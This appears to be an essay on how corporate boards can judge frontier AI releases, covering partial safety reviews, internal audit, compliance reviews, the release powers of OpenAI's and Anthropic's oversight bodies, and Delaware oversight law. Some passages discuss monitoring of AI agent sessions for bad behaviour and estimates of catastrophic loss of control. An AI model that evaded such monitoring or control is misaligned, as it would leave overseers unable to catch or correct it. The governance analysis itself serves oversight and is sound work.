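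Approval should also have an expiry date, because the company keeps changing the system. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of a change that introduces a new material flaw. Two months after the partial review, the chance of a flaw would be back at 20%. After a review with full coverage, it would pass the 10% limit in about six weeks and return to 20% in a little over five months. The 3% is invented, and directors could replace it with an estimate based on how often past changes have caused problems.

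Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, further training, new integrations or a serious incident can require an update to the report on the model's risks. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in some cases, such as when it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A board could use the recorded conditions as grounds for ending an approval, but six months is a long interval for a company that can replace its leading model within weeks.

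The board can also extend the review. With the same detection rate, the reviewer would have to cover about 74% of the places where a flaw could lie to bring the chance of a flaw down to 10%. She can reach 10% sooner if she knows which unchecked areas are most likely to contain a flaw. Suppose 35% of the original chance of a flaw lies in the inventory of machines, which she could check in two days, and 25% in training records that would take two months. Checking only the inventory would lower the chance of a flaw to just under 10%, while checking only the training records would leave it at 11%, which is too high for approval.

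If even a clean extended review would leave the chance above the limit, the board shouldn't spend months on the review. It can restrict the use further or refuse. Refusal doesn't require proof that the system is dangerous, because the developer must show that it is safe. The board should also refuse if management withholds the most important evidence and offers no substitute.

### Internal audit

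Some gaps can be closed by people who already work for the company. Internal auditors check a company's risk management and controls and report directly to its board. Listed companies and banks routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what they could examine at an AI developer:

- **The model**, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves.
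- **The systems around it**, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- **Governance**, including who can approve a release, who can override a safety decision and whether bad news reaches the board.

The last of these is the cheapest to audit and changes most slowly, but a company can have good paperwork and still follow bad practices. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures in 2017, when attackers broke into its systems through known vulnerabilities that nobody had patched.

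Internal auditors can read material that a company won't show to outsiders. In the monitoring case, there could be as many as 22,600 bad sessions by the outside reviewer's figures, mainly because she couldn't open 20,000 relevant sessions. Suppose an internal auditor reads 300 of those 20,000 at random and finds no bad ones. If he notices 70% of bad sessions, as the reviewer did, he can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 290 of the 20,000 are bad. That lowers the upper limit on the total to about 2,900. The board has to trust the auditor for this figure, but it no longer has to choose between assuming that all the sessions the reviewer couldn't open are bad and ignoring them.

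Outsiders may say that a company with only internal auditors is checking its own work. Someone who moves from a safety team into internal audit may also end up reviewing controls she recently designed, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company decides what to audit and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive records can then stay with internal staff. The arrangement can also change over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

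Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and guidance recommends a review every quarter. High-risk areas usually get an annual audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. They recommend shorter reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks for controls such as logging. A short review gives only limited assurance, as does any audit without access to the necessary technical evidence.

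Few developers had promised anything of this kind by 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and seven got 0% for the involvement of internal audit. The scores are based only on what the companies published, so some may have involved internal auditors without mentioning it.

### Compliance reviews

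A compliance review checks whether the company followed its own safety policy. A safety case's claim that a monitor works might be correct even though the company regularly skips the meeting where someone is supposed to read the monitor's results. Reviewers who test only the monitor would miss the skipped meetings.

Gomez and colleagues draw on Aidan Homewood and colleagues' 2025 proposal for compliance reviews by outsiders. The proposal sorts the evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence includes policies, organisation charts and board minutes. Procedural evidence describes how staff are meant to carry out the policies. Operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical evidence includes logs, test results and the model itself. In the monitoring case, the policy may require a response within 30 minutes, and the rota may show an engineer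 on duty every night. If engineers mute the alerts at weekends, a reviewer would find out only by interviewing staff or checking the alert system.

Boards should therefore ask which kinds of evidence a compliance reviewer saw. If she saw only the first two, she can confirm that the company has suitable rules but not that anyone follows them.

A compliance review is also only as useful as the policy it checks. Stelling and colleagues measured the 12 policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other hazardous industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company can hardly violate a promise to consider something, so a board learns very little from a clean compliance report on such a policy. California's frontier AI law allows fines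 of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, which gives companies a reason both to follow their policies and to keep them vague.

### Which boards can stop a release?

A board can choose among these options only if it has the power to stop management. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares OpenAI's arrangements with those at Anthropic, which went public on 19 November. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds details from Anthropic's prospectus.

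| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Seven directors, two of whom form a safety and risk committee | Designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company |
| Power over a release | Can halt it, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds | Unclear from the prospectus | None directly |
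| Power over people | The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company | Can replace the chief executive, as boards usually can | Can appoint and remove four of the seven directors |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power, which comes from an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. But the committee has to step in to use it, because the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

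At Anthropic, it is harder to tell who is responsible. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing a dangerous model go to the board. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it appoints. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust has been subject to a similar check from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the Trust, describes a safeguard that depended on a large majority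 of shareholders.

These bodies' powers are clearer than their rights to information. OpenAI commits to presenting material changes in its governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. That commitment does not by itself entitle them to see every refusal, failed test or dissenting opinion. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, but under the terms of one pilot. Anthropic says that the trustees advise its board and leadership on critical decisions about AI risk. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, writes that the trustees often attend board meetings, citing a person familiar with the matter. Trustees who attend by invitation still depend on management for the papers.

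Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors have ultimate responsibility for it but also oversee a search engine, a video platform and a cloud business. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the shareholder votes, according to Weinberg, so directors who opposed him on safety could lose their seats. Meta also funds an Oversight Board, but it can overrule the company only on removing content from its platforms, not on releasing a model. In their 2025 scoring, Stelling and colleagues gave neither company's safety policy any credit for a dedicated executive risk officer. Google and Meta have since signed the Accord, in which they promise an independent board committee.

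### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have set out what directors must do about serious risks. Directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. These cases are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just an honest mistake.

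In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over a board's failure of oversight to go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to report problems, and managers had received worrying test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for a board-level system to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company with a single product.

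Two years later, a Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee focused on financial risks. Management reported to the board on safety only occasionally, and its reports were mostly about production and business strategy. Employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors.

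After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors waited about a week for the chief executive's account. Their first call about it was optional, and they didn't formally discuss it until a scheduled meeting in December. The chief executive assured them that the aircraft was safe, and according to the complaint they accepted this without checking it. The second crash followed in March 2019. The court ruled that the shareholders could sue the directors for having no proper reporting system and for ignoring the warning from the first crash.

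The courts were deciding only whether the cases could continue, not whether the allegations were true. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A Delaware court could plausibly consider model safety mission critical for a company whose main product is an AI model. Directors of such a company should make sure that they receive safety reports on a schedule, including unfavourable ones, and that the minutes show they discussed them. A coverage statement would help, but it also creates a record of what the directors knew. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, but they would find it difficult to claim this protection for a question that the expert said in her report she didn't examine.

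The duty still requires little of directors. Those who read a qualified report, discuss it seriously and then approve a risky release have probably met it. Shareholder suits of this kind also seek compensation for the company's losses, so they are a poor way to protect everyone else.

### Do directors have the expertise and the incentive?

Critics can object that all this demands too much of directors, most of whom can't judge a technical argument about AI and have reasons not to stop a profitable release.

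The objection about expertise has some basis. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust includes the economist Ben Bernanke and a national security expert, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. thezvi writes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

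However, many of the useful questions about a partial review don't require a specialist. A director who doesn't know how a model works can still ask what the reviewer didn't see, who chose the sample and when the conclusion expires. An executive from the drug industry is already used to decisions that depend on whether someone has reported all the trials. Non-specialists will find it harder to recognise that a test measures the wrong thing, or that the safety case omits a danger. To catch those problems, the board needs at least one expert member or an adviser whom management didn't choose.

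OpenAI's committee now has such a member in Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave subjective estimates of the risk of catastrophic loss of control, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment largely answers the objection about expertise for that committee, but he wants the public to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and doesn't ask them to rely on his appointment.

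Incentives are a harder problem. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, but directors elsewhere could still conclude that they will lose their seats if they confront a popular chief executive. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) argues that the attempt to protect safety backfired because directors and researchers who cared about it have left, and that the 2025 restructuring has not fixed the problem.

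The restructuring gave OpenAI's committee an explicit power to halt releases, which should make it harder for management to claim that the committee has overstepped. But a legal power doesn't protect directors from employees who threaten to leave or investors who threaten to withdraw. A narrow decision, such as suspending one team's agents until a reviewer has read their logs, is less likely to provoke such threats than dismissing the chief executive. Boards that have only drastic options may never use them, which is another reason to use conditions and partial approvals.

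Competition also discourages boards from refusing a release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor, reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board can use the same argument to approve any release, however bad the audit report.

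Directors have some reasons to act. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, and the company warns investors in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Ignoring a risk can also be expensive. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject for years. But a settlement comes long after the harm and could not make up for a catastrophe.

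Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose overseers with secure funding and fixed terms who make binding decisions and publish their reasons. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in this design. They report more than 200 decisions that bound Meta, and say that it adopted about 75% of the board's 300 or so recommendations at least in part. These figures show that a company can accept outside decisions, but not that it would accept an expensive one, since restoring a deleted post costs much less than delaying a model. In July, Yoshino and Lemos also criticised Anthropic's Trust for operating in "near-total opacity", with one-year terms and an unpublished governing agreement.

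A board can partly protect itself from these pressures by writing down, before the review starts, which results would lead it to approve, restrict or refuse. For example, the committee could decide in advance to stop the administrators' agents if the reviewer reports that she couldn't examine the administrators' sessions. Directors can still change their minds, as Anthropic did about its pledge, but they would have to record why.
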